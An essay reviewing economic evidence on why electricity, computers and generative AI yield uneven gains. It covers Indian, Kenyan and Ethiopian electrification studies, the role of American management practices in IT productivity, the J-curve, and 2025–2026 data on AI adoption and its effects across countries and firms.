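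Electricity might still have worked differently in the north-west for some other reason, such as the climate. One test compared the guar districts with 1,000 randomly chosen groups of districts from the same three states, each treated as if it were the guar group. The real guar districts showed a larger effect than almost all of these groups. Districts outside the first wave, where the 300-person rule never applied, also showed no jump at 300 people.

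Guar processing is the likely mechanism. Factories use a lot of electricity to heat guar seeds, scour off their hulls and mill them into powder. In first-wave guar districts, firms with ten or more employees in industries that include guar processing gained about 19 employees relative to similar firms elsewhere. Small firms in those industries also became more common.

The size of the village effect is hard to believe, however. Only 148 of the villages were in guar districts. According to Burlig and Preonas, crossing the cut-off raised the share of villages with power for businesses by just 4.3 percentage points nationally. If the same was true in guar districts, and only the villages that gained business power changed, their non-farm workforce would have had to grow by

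6.1 / 0.043 = 142 per cent of the population

which is impossible. Perhaps the programme did much more in guar districts than elsewhere, or helped villages that already had some power. Otherwise the estimate is too high by chance. The checks with randomly chosen districts make it unlikely that the whole effect is an accident, so the study is better evidence that electricity and demand are complements than of how strongly they reinforce each other.

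By 2013, eligibility had raised employment as a share of population by 9 percentage points more in guar villages than in villages elsewhere. Fetter and Usmani describe this as a rise in total employment, but the figures come from a census of non-farm establishments, so they may reflect people leaving farm work rather than more people working.

### Subsidised connections in Kenya

*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) studied 2,289 households without an electricity connection in 150 communities in western Kenya. A connection normally cost $398. The researchers chose 75 communities at random and offered households there a connection for $284, $171 or nothing, depending on the community.

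Nearly everyone accepted a free connection, but only 24 per cent accepted one at $171 and 7 per cent at $284. Lee and colleagues estimated from these choices that a connection was worth about $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost about $739, even if the whole community joined at once.

Connected households used very little power, and their spending on electricity rose by only about $2 a month. Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found no clear improvement in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. The average effect on the main economic measures was 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06, so a large gain is unlikely.

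Some households may have wanted a connection but been unable to raise the money within the eight weeks allowed. When interviewers asked about a hypothetical price of $171, 58 per cent said they would pay it, but only 27 per cent said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. Lack of credit therefore probably reduced demand. Even the answers given without a deadline imply that households valued a connection at about $447 on average, well below the cost.

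A second paper, *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019), examines whether some of these households gained more than others. Those willing to pay a substantial price for a connection went on to own 83 per cent more types of appliance, while those who would connect only for free bought no more than before. The first group also seemed to do better in work and health, but it was too small to be sure. Its members were richer and better educated on average, which suggests that money for appliances was a complement to electricity. Yet an index of income, education and similar measures did not predict who would gain, so something harder to observe, such as ambition or a business idea, may have mattered more.

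The American programme of the 1930s provided more of the complements to electricity. It lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build power lines and promoted uses such as milk cooling and spray irrigation. Loans for appliances were also available. Income per head in the United States was about eight times as high as in Kenya or India when their programmes began. Lee and colleagues cite research that found lasting economic benefits from the American programme, though it coincided with many other New Deal policies.

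### Roads and power in Ethiopia and South Africa

Evidence from Ethiopia seems to contradict the Kenyan result. *Rural Electrification, Migration and Structural Transformation* (Fried and Lagakos, 2017) compared villages that got electricity between 2012 and 2014 with villages that still had none. In the newly connected villages, the share of households with a non-farm business roughly doubled, mostly through shops and trading. More farmers irrigated their land, presumably with electric pumps, and crop yields rose. Fewer people moved away.

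The two studies may have found different results because they measured different changes. Every community in the Kenyan trial already had a transformer, and the government had given priority to connecting market centres, schools and clinics. The trial therefore measured the benefit of extending power to homes. In Ethiopia, whole villages got grid power for the first time, and farms and shops could use it too.

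The Ethiopian evidence is weaker, though, because nobody assigned electricity at random. The two groups of villages were alike in 2012 on nearly all of about two dozen characteristics, including distance from the capital and access to paved roads. But officials may have chosen villages they expected to grow, or made other improvements there at the same time.

Roads are an obvious candidate. Moneke (2019), in *Can Big Push Infrastructure Unlock Development?*, points out that governments often build roads and power lines together, while researchers have mostly studied them separately. Dappe and Lebrand (2024) found that in the Horn of Africa and around Lake Chad, access to both paved roads and electricity moved workers from farming into manufacturing and services, and adding fast internet moved more of them. This fits the idea that a workshop needs both power and a way to reach customers.

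In India, neither electricity nor roads seems to have done much alone. Burlig and Preonas cite a study of the national rural roads programme that also found no meaningful economic effects. As in the workshop example, two changes that each look worthless alone may be valuable together. The guar villages can't be used to test this, because they had at most 350 people and the roads programme required at least 500.

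Uncertainty about roads also affects the best-known study with a large positive result. In 2011 the economist Taryn Dinkelman examined South Africa's electrification drive after apartheid. Power lines cost more to build on steep ground, so she used the slope of the land as an instrument for whether a community got electricity. She estimated that electrification raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from 7 per cent.

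This method works only if slope affected employment through electricity alone. Lee and colleagues report that Gunther Bensch, Gunnar Gotz and Jörg Peters found that slope was related to employment even in areas without electrification, and found evidence that it influenced where roads were built. Distance from Mainz had a similar weakness as an instrument for printing. Dinkelman had run her own checks, but her estimate may include the effect of roads. If so, it could still fairly measure how South Africa's spending on electricity and roads together affected women's employment, but it would exaggerate what electricity would do in a place without the roads.

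### From villages to whole countries

These studies cover short periods. The main Indian results come from three to five years after the programme reached a district, and the Kenyan ones from within three years of connection. Factory owners took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors, and villages may also need a long time to attract firms or train electricians.

Longer studies tend to find larger effects, but they also cover larger expansions of the electricity supply. Lee and colleagues describe one that followed Brazilian counties over several decades and found large gains in employment and living standards. During the second half of the twentieth century, Brazil extended its transmission lines from 2,359 to 167,443 kilometres and built many power stations. The study used geography to predict where the grid would go, so it shares some of the South African study's problems.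 It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the Brazilian and Indian results is due to time, scale or method.

Many villages that officials count as electrified have no power for much of the day. In India, fewer than 5 per cent of electrified villages had a 24-hour supply. In Nigeria almost 60 per cent of people had a connection in 2016, but most had to rely on small diesel generators. Disappointing results from electrification in such places may be weak evidence of what a steady supply would do, especially for a mill or a cold store.

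The best-designed Indian estimates also apply only to villages of about 300 people, while the median Indian village in the household survey that Burlig and Preonas used had about 1,900. Comparing villages within a country misses any benefit that reaches all of them, such as cheaper goods from electrified towns, and would therefore understate electricity's value to the nation.

Evidence from the American South also suggests that the guar result may not hold everywhere. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large government power and development scheme that began in the 1930s. The scheme's benefits were about the same in farming counties as in counties that already had some manufacturing. Counties there apparently did not need an existing industry to benefit, perhaps because the scheme was large enough to attract new ones.

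Village studies can also overstate the national gain if jobs move from one place to another. In guar districts outside the first wave of electrification, large firms in guar-related industries shrank by about nine employees each. Fetter and Usmani treat this as further evidence that the boom and electricity were complements. But some of the processing jobs may have moved to districts with better power, in which case they were not new to India.

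## Computers in the United States and Europe

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists called this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox.

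Productivity growth then slowed further. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that labour productivity in American business outside farming rose by 0.83 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1 per cent between 1950 and 1972. Some economists thought official statistics were missing the gains from computers, while others thought enthusiasts had oversold them. David expected the gains to come late, as they had with electric motors in factories.

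Computers were also still a small part of the economy. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993 and the stock of software by 15 per cent, but that they earned only about 0.9 and 0.7 per cent of national income. Their contribution to annual growth was therefore about

(17 × 0.009) + (15 × 0.007) = 0.26 percentage points

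David accepted that this might be right, but it did not explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

After 1995, growth in output per hour sped up in the United States and slowed in Europe. The American rate rose from 1.3 per cent a year between 1980 and 1995 to 2.2 per cent between 1995 and 2006, while the European rate fell from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent. Over 11 years, the later rates raised output per hour by 27 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in Europe. Part of Europe's slowdown may have been a side effect of labour reforms that brought less skilled people into work, but most economists think a substantial gap remains after allowing for this.

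Unlike the villages in India and Kenya, businesses in the United States and Europe already had reliable power, good roads and well-off customers, and they could buy the same computers at similar prices. European industries that made computers and chips improved about as much as American ones, but Europe fell behind in the industries that used computers heavily, especially retail, wholesale and finance.

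### American companies in Britain

In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) asked whether the advantage came from American laws, customers or workers, in which case American companies should lose it when they operate abroad, or from the way the companies were run, in which case they might keep it. Britain was a good place to check because foreign companies owned many businesses there and the statistics office had detailed records of spending on information technology (IT).

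Bloom and colleagues report that the data covered 11,064 establishments, such as shops, offices and factories, from 1995 to 2003. American multinationals owned about 8 per cent of them, other multinationals (including British ones) owned 31 per cent, and the rest belonged to British firms without foreign operations. The sample left out financial services, where productivity is hard to measure.

In simplified form, the production function was

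ln(Q/L) = a × ln(C/L) + b × US × ln(C/L) + c × M × ln(C/L) + other terms

where Q is output, L is the number of workers and C is the value of the establishment's IT equipment. US is 1 if the owner is an American multinational and M is 1 if it is another multinational. The coefficient a therefore measures how output varies with IT in a purely British firm, and b is the additional effect under American ownership. The other terms allow for materials, other equipment, ownership itself and trends in each industry.

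The table gives the results as the extra output per worker associated with 10 per cent more IT per worker. These results come from the most demanding version of the calculation, which compares each establishment with itself over time.

| Owner | Industries that use IT heavily | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 0.47% | 0.09% |
| Other multinational | 0.11% | 0.16% |
| British firm without foreign operations | 0.12% | 0.15% |

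American owners stood out only in the industries that used IT heavily, which were also the ones where American productivity had accelerated at home. For all industries together, this version of the calculation found no clear American advantage. (The article puts the effect of doubling IT under American ownership at 4.9 per cent in the IT-heavy industries, but the equation implies about 3.5 per cent.)

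Relative to the average for their industry, American-owned establishments also had 32 percentage points more IT per worker than those of other multinationals. But this explained very little of their lead in productivity, which depended more on how much they got out of their IT than on how much they had. Allowing for the amount of IT narrowed their lead over other multinationals' establishments with similar inputs from 3.2 percentage points to 3.0.

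Bloom and colleagues checked several other explanations. Multinationals can shift profits between countries by changing the prices their branches charge each other, which might make American branches in Britain look more productive than they were. But that should also have distorted the results for materials and other equipment, and only IT showed a clear difference. If the American advantage arose because only the best companies expand to another continent, other multinationals from outside Europe, such as Japanese ones, should have had a similar advantage, but they did not.

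They also made a rough estimate of how much this mattered for the whole American economy. IT per hour worked was growing by about 22 per cent a year in both the United States and Europe, and industries that used it heavily employed about half of all workers. The additional American growth was therefore

0.22 × 0.037 × 0.5 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points a year

This is about half of the gap with Europe, which was at least 0.8 points. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.037 alone means the share could be anywhere from about one-eighth to nine-tenths. The estimate also assumes that companies in the United States got as much extra benefit from IT as American branches in Britain did.

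### British businesses with new owners

American companies might have bought British businesses that were already good at using computers. To check this, Bloom and colleagues studied establishments that changed owners in the IT-heavy industries, using records from up to three years before and after the purchase.

Before they were sold, the establishments that American companies bought got no more out of their IT than those bought by others. After an American takeover, a 10 per cent increase in IT was associated with about 0.5 per cent more output per worker than the same increase after a British takeover. For takeovers by other multinationals, the difference from British takeovers was less than 0.1 per cent and not statistically significant. The American advantage was small in the first year and became clear only in the second and third, which suggests that the new owners needed time to reorganise.

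These establishments stayed in Britain after the sale, with much the same customers, workforce and laws, so their improvement can't be due to operating in the United States. It also can't be a general effect of takeovers or foreign ownership, because establishments bought by other multinationals didn't show the same improvement.

The evidence that American buyers were not picking the best users of IT is weaker, because there were only 261 observations from before the takeovers, compared with 1,006 from afterwards. The estimated IT advantage of businesses that Americans later bought was slightly negative, but so imprecise that the true advantage could have been as large before the sale as after it. The key differences between the periods before and after takeover, and between American and other multinational buyers, are significant only at the 10 per cent level. American companies may also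 have chosen businesses that they thought they could improve, in which case buying a random British shop would have achieved less.

The takeovers also don't show what the new owners changed. They might have brought better managers, but they might also have brought better suppliers or experience with a particular computer system. Bloom and colleagues therefore needed to measure management directly.

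### Hiring, promotion and pay

In 2006 a team of 51 interviewers telephoned managers at about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted its employees, and kept asking for examples until they could score each practice from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring them, so they had less reason to give flattering answers.

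Bloom and colleagues focused on the four of the 18 questions that they called "people management". Firms scored highly if they worked hard to recruit talented people, promoted staff for performance rather than length of service, rewarded good work and dealt quickly with poor performers, including by dismissing them. American firms scored more than half a standard deviation above the average firm in the survey. Their European branches also scored well, so European labour law did not prevent these practices.

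Firms often have to change people's jobs to benefit from computers. In the 1980s, for example, cash machines reduced American banks' need for tellers, while desktop computers let ordinary staff sell mortgages and insurance, which had mostly been the branch manager's job. Regional managers could monitor branches from a distance, so banks needed fewer managers in each branch. A bank that promoted only by seniority, or could not move or replace its staff, would presumably have benefited less from the same machines.

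To test this, Bloom and colleagues matched the scores of 720 firms in seven European countries with the firms' accounts and number of computers per worker. American-owned firms again got more out of IT. But when the researchers accounted for the possibility that well-managed firms of any nationality benefit more from computers, the additional American effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Other kinds of management, such as setting targets and monitoring production, were not significantly linked with IT. Having more graduates did not explain the result either.

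This is good evidence that people management and IT are complements, but it does not establish that better promotion rules make computers more productive. The survey was done in 2006, but the accounts went back to 1999, so some firms may have adopted these practices after doing well. The remaining American effect was also too imprecise to rule out a substantial advantage from something else. And a practice that raises output may not be good for employees. Bloom and colleagues described American practices as different, without assuming that they were better.

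### Italy, Spain and Portugal

Productivity growth was even weaker in southern Europe than in Europe as a whole. In *The IT Revolution and Southern Europe's Two Lost Decades*, Schivardi and Schmitz (2020) attribute much of this to poor management, which they think made IT less useful.

| | Productivity growth, 1995–2015, % a year | IT capital in 2014 (1995 = 1) | Share of the gap with Germany that their model explains, 1995–2008 |
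|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 | 4.6 | |
| Germany | 1.1 | 4.0 | |
| Spain | 0.1 | 3.7 | 47% |
| Portugal | 0.5 | 2.6 | 81% |
| Italy | 0.1 | 1.5 | 35% |

(Productivity is output per hour, leaving out the contribution of capital other than IT.)

Italy's IT capital grew very little, which partly explains its weak productivity growth. But Spain's IT capital grew almost as fast as Germany's, and Spanish productivity hardly rose.

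Italian firms seem to have wanted less IT than German firms did, which makes sense if they expected to gain less from it. Access was not the main obstacle. In 2014 nearly all firms in both countries had internet connections, at similar speeds. Of the firms that wanted to hire IT specialists, 30 per cent in Italy reported difficulty, compared with 52 per cent in Germany.

Schivardi and Schmitz also compared 1,361 firms in nine countries, including Poland and the United States. Within firms of average management quality, adopting more software was not associated with higher productivity. Within firms that scored one standard deviation above average on management, a typical increase in software was associated with a productivity rise of about 1.4 per cent. This is similar to the workshop example, where the machine added little until the owner reorganised.

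A model of two regions, identical except that management is less effective in the South, extends the firm-level findings to whole countries. In the model, introducing IT widens the gap between the regions because Southern firms adopt less of it and gain less from it, and because management becomes more important to the whole economy. Some skilled workers also leave for better wages in the North, though this has little effect on productivity in the model. The actual net outflow of graduates from southern Europe to other large rich countries rose about eightfold between 2000 and 2010.

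The percentages in the table depend on the assumption that management is the only difference between North and South. If, for example, slow courts or expensive credit also reduced Italian firms' gains from IT, the model could not separate those effects from the effect of bad management. Schivardi and Schmitz also advise caution about the model's policy predictions, one of which is that subsidising IT in southern Europe would widen the gap further.

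The timing is some independent evidence that bad management became a serious handicap when IT arrived. Among 12 rich countries, management scores had no relationship with productivity growth between 1985 and 1995 but a strong one between 1995 and 2008. If bad management slowed growth regardless of IT, it should have done so in both periods. However, interviewers began collecting the scores only in 2002, and 12 countries is a small sample.

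A rival explanation is that the creation of the euro brought large amounts of money into southern Europe, much of which went to unproductive firms. Schivardi and Schmitz accept that this may account for part of the gap their model leaves unexplained.

In 2017, the economists Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales tested several explanations for Italy's slowdown and blamed "familism and cronyism". They argued that Italian firms often choose and promote managers for loyalty or family ties rather than merit. This fits the results on American promotion practices. A computer system that records how well each branch or salesperson is doing is less useful to an owner who won't act on the information. Loyalty may have been a reasonable basis for promotion earlier, when owners had fewer ways to check on their managers. That would help explain why southern Europe grew very quickly between 1945 and 1995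 despite its institutional problems.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a company takes staff time and money, and national statistics mostly don't count the result as an asset. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes this uncounted spending as going towards developing new processes, products and business models and training people to use them. It shows how leaving this out can make productivity look too low at first and too high later. Measured productivity dips before it rises, which gives the curve its J shape.

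Suppose a firm normally produces 100 units of goods a year. For two years, its employees spend a tenth of their time, worth 10 units a year, learning a new computer system and redesigning their work around it. From the third year, the new methods add 6 units a year, an ordinary return on what the firm spent.

| | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 90 | 106 |
| New methods created, valued at cost | 10 | 0 |
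| Inputs that statisticians count | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution of the new methods, which they miss | 0 | 6 |
| Measured productivity | 90 / 100 = 0.90 | 106 / 100 = 1.06 |
| Productivity with everything counted | (90 + 10) / 100 = 1.00 | 106 / (100 + 6) = 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by 18 per cent, although the firm is equally productive throughout. Statisticians miss part of what the firm produces in the first two years and part of what it uses later.

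When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added estimates of this hidden investment in computer hardware and software to the American figures, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure. In their working paper, they had put the difference at 11.3 per cent for the end of 2004. The official figures therefore missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. This is a sizeable amount for a period after the surge, when one might have expected companies to be benefiting from their earlier investment. The researchers think that software firms and their customers were still making large hidden investments.

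The J-curve could explain part of the Solow paradox, because American companies were spending heavily on reorganisation before 1995. It explains Italy less well. If Italian firms had been at an earlier stage, their productivity should eventually have surged, but it was still almost flat in 2015. They had also bought little IT, so they probably weren't making huge hidden investments in using it. After 20 years, poor management is a more convincing explanation, although a supporter of the J-curve could always reply that the benefits will come later.

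### Regulation, market size and the end of the surge

Economists have also attributed the American lead to lighter regulation, stronger competition and a larger market. A retailer with thousands of stores can spread the cost of a stock-control system more widely than one with fifty. Less strict laws may also make it easier to open new stores and close old ones. The British results show that American companies could do well without these conditions, but the conditions may have shaped the companies. Bloom and colleagues found that countries with more flexible employment laws had much higher people-management scores, with a correlation of 0.71. They also think American firms are better managed partly because they face more competition and because fewer pass to the founder's eldest son.

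Regulation and management are hard to separate as explanations for the American lead. German firms scored well on people management despite strict labour laws, so firms can be well managed without American-style law. Regulations can also limit IT adoption by keeping firms small, since a small firm has less output over which to spread the cost of a system. Schivardi and Schmitz cite evidence that such rules matter in France but make little difference in Italy.

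The mix of industries is a less promising explanation. Southern European productivity grew slowly in almost every industry, so having too many farms or hotels can't be the main problem. Europe's main weakness was not in making computers either. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that Japan's strength in electronics did not allow it to overtake the United States.

The American surge faded after about 2005. Bloom and colleagues suggest it faded because IT prices were no longer falling as fast. By their formula, if IT per hour had grown by 8 per cent a year instead of 22, equally good American management would have added only about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth rather than 0.4. Better management can therefore add much more to growth while a technology is spreading quickly than it does afterwards.

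But productivity growth was lower after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides by Syverson (2022). In Australia it fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent a year. Slower progress in IT could have affected all these countries at once, but so could the financial crisis of 2008.

In 2012 Bloom and colleagues wrote that American firms might pull ahead again in another wave of rapid technological change because of the way they manage people. That would happen only if firms managed this way gained more from the new technology than others, as they had with computers.

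## The same AI models in different countries, firms and hands

The new wave of technology that Bloom and colleagues imagined in 2012 may have begun in 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. A Bombay mill owner had to ship his machines from Lancashire and install them, but in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a new generative AI model on the day it comes out. If two people use the same model and get different results, the difference must come from the users, their tasks or their surroundings.

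Four years is a short time to judge, though. American factories took almost 40 years to benefit much from electric motors. Most careful studies of AI's effects cover only two or three years and involve models that companies have since replaced.

### Users in richer and poorer countries

Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8 per cent worldwide and 33.0 per cent in the United States, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3 per cent, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ in *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). Thailand's share was 13.4 per cent.

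Microsoft also groups countries into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

| Share using generative AI | North | South | Gap, percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

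Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes this as a widening divide. The gap has widened in percentage points, but the ratio of use between the two groups has barely changed. If the South were simply following the North with a delay, the gap in points would also widen at first and narrow later, so these figures don't yet show whether the difference is a delay or will last.

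Lack of access explains a good part of the gap. In the South 65.7 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 90.1 per cent in the North. About 23 per cent of internet users in the South and 31 per cent in the North used AI in the first quarter of 2026. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users still used AI at the 23 per cent rate, the share of its population using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, closing nearly half of the gap. The actual rise would probably be smaller, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those online. Microsoft also reports that 70.1 per cent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2 per cent in the South.

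Until recently, AI models worked much better in English than in other languages, so people in different countries were not really getting the same technology. On a widely used test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Use then grew quickly in Japan, and in South Korea it rose from 30.7 per cent of working-age people in late 2025 to 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft thinks the models' improvement in local languages was one of the main causes. Japan's new national AI policies took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth there came from the policies and how much from better models.

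Microsoft's figures are rough for the poorest countries. Where Microsoft has too little data, it uses the regional average, so several African countries have identical values (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). A related page, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the measure excludes AI built into other software.

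### Claude use and national income

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, measures something closer to total use. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1 per cent of working-age people and 2 per cent of the use scores 2. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. By July 2026 Australia ranked first, with a score above six (Tarre 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

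Australia was only 11th in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter. Anthropic's index combines how many people use Claude with how much they use it, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT will appear to lag in AI use, as will one where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China. Microsoft's measure covers more products, but not how much people use them.

Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more income per head used about 0.7 per cent more Claude per head. If that relationship held over a wide range, a country with ten times the income per head would use about five times as much Claude per head (10^0.7 = 5.0). Anthropic (2026) wrote in January that income still explained the differences between countries well. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, finds in Anthropic's own data that the relationship fails among middle-income countries, where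 much of the world's population lives. Both can be right, because income may explain the difference between Nigeria and Singapore well and still be useless for comparing the countries in the middle.

Even a reliable link with income would not show which features of rich countries matter. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, show that richer countries also sent more telegrams per person in 1900, had more telephone lines in 1950 and used the internet more in 2000. They suggest several reasons why poorer countries adopt technology slowly, including weak schooling, poor management, scarce credit and inventions designed for richer countries' needs, and any of these could apply to AI.

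American states share a language, a currency and most of their laws, and Claude use became noticeably more even across them in the months before the January 2026 report. If that pace continues, use per person will be equal across the country in two to five years. Anthropic found no such convergence between countries. So far, gaps in use seem to be closing much faster between similar places than between very different ones.

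### What people do with the same model

People in the poorest countries use Claude for coursework more than people elsewhere do, and people in rich countries have the highest rates of personal use. A student in Lagos and a programmer in Sydney may both use it regularly, but the student's gain may not appear in economic output for years, if ever.

The software around a model also affects how people use it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) compares ordinary chat and Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, with Claude Code, a tool that carries out long programming jobs and other tasks with little supervision. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but a single human request in Claude Code. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much of the decision-making was left to Claude, Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher than the other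 conversations, and 0.26 points higher when both ran on the same mid-range model, Sonnet. Most of the difference therefore came from the product and the way people used it. The models differed too. Opus, a stronger model, ran 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions and 10 per cent of the other conversations, so people who say they use Claude are often using quite different systems.

Use was also more intensive in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations involved about twice as much text, including the model's internal reasoning, as those from the worst-paid third. Users also wrote more messages in the conversations about better-paid work, so the model wasn't simply doing the work for them.

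Employers can change how many of their workers use AI. In the 2025 version of their study of Danish workplaces, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that 83 per cent of workers in occupations suited to chatbots used them when their employer encouraged it, and 47 per cent when it did not. Access probably doesn't explain the gap, since Denmark is rich and well connected and nearly all these workers could have opened a chatbot on their phones. But encouragement may not have caused the whole difference, because employers probably encourage chatbots most where they are most useful.

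### Danish pay and American hiring

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys to official records of pay and hours, so their study is some of the best evidence on what happens after people adopt AI. As in the comparison of Indian districts, they followed two groups over time, in this case adopters and similar non-adopters. They assumed that without AI adoption, pay would have risen equally in both groups.

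In the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied, most employers had introduced chatbot schemes, and workers reported that the tools helped. Yet their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for either individual workers or whole workplaces. According to a summary under the study's earlier title, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption. The result was the same for heavy users, for workplaces that had invested substantially and for workers who said they had gained a lot.

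Users in the 2025 version still reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, which they may have spent doing the job better or taking more breaks. Employers may also have kept the gains. Rigid Danish pay agreements are a less likely explanation for the unchanged pay, because pay did not change in occupations with flexible pay either. The content of jobs did change. A University of Chicago summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) describes employers adding tasks such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems.

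The pattern in American payroll records seems to be different. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied millions of workers whose employers used the payroll company ADP. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. The researchers first estimated this relative fall at 13 per cent and later at 16 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The comparison allows for anything that affected all of an employer's staff equally, such as a bad year for the firm.

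The two studies compare different things, so they do not establish that American employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while Danish ones do not. The Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss a fall in hiring that affected a whole occupation. The American study compares occupations, so it may include the effects of higher interest rates or of technology companies having hired too many people during the pandemic. The total number of American software developers rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, according to Microsoft. The number of the youngest developers could still have fallen, but there was no general loss of programming jobs of the kind some people expected.

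### Firms that report no gain

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent said their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only about an hour and a half a week. Since most of the firms used AI, light use and low returns from it are better explanations for the missing gains than lack of access.

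Some firms may even have lost productivity at first, as the J-curve predicts during reorganisation. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive in the short run, with the largest losses in older firms. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later. About a third of the loss in older establishments came from dropping management practices such as monitoring production closely.

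This is direct evidence for a J-curve in AI, but it comes from an older generation of the technology. Factories were mostly using systems that predict faults or recognise images, and fitting those to a production line is much more work than starting to use a chatbot. The later gains were also measured only among firms that survived, so they leave out early adopters that went bankrupt.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that reorganisation still matters. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved redesigning people's roles around the model, as the best uses of electric motors had involved redesigning the factory. Companies described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who had presumably found the product worth paying for, so the interviews can't show how common such success is.

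A trial with 515 young companies gives better evidence, because the companies that got help were chosen at random. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, showed some founders how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Their firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the comparison group and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue. All the firms could buy the same models, so some had been held back by not knowing where to use them. The revenue gains were concentrated among the most successful firms, and a few such firms can raise an average a great deal, so 1.9 is a poor guide to what an ordinary company would gain.

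### A business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

An earlier trial in Kenya removed most of the differences between countries and firms and still found very uneven results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI adviser on WhatsApp, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the rest a standard business guide. They then tracked everyone's revenue and profits for several months.

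On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. Owners whose businesses were doing better than most at the start improved their results by about 15 per cent, while results fell by about 8 per cent for those who were doing worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers think the difference came from which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out. Cutting prices, for example, might bring one shop new customers but only reduce another's profit on each sale.

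Judgement therefore complemented the AI, much as good management had complemented computers in southern Europe. But the trial split owners by past results, and successful owners may also have had more savings, better locations or more loyal customers, any of which could make advice easier to act on. Small-business profits also vary a lot from month to month, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the difference between the groups is fairly convincing.

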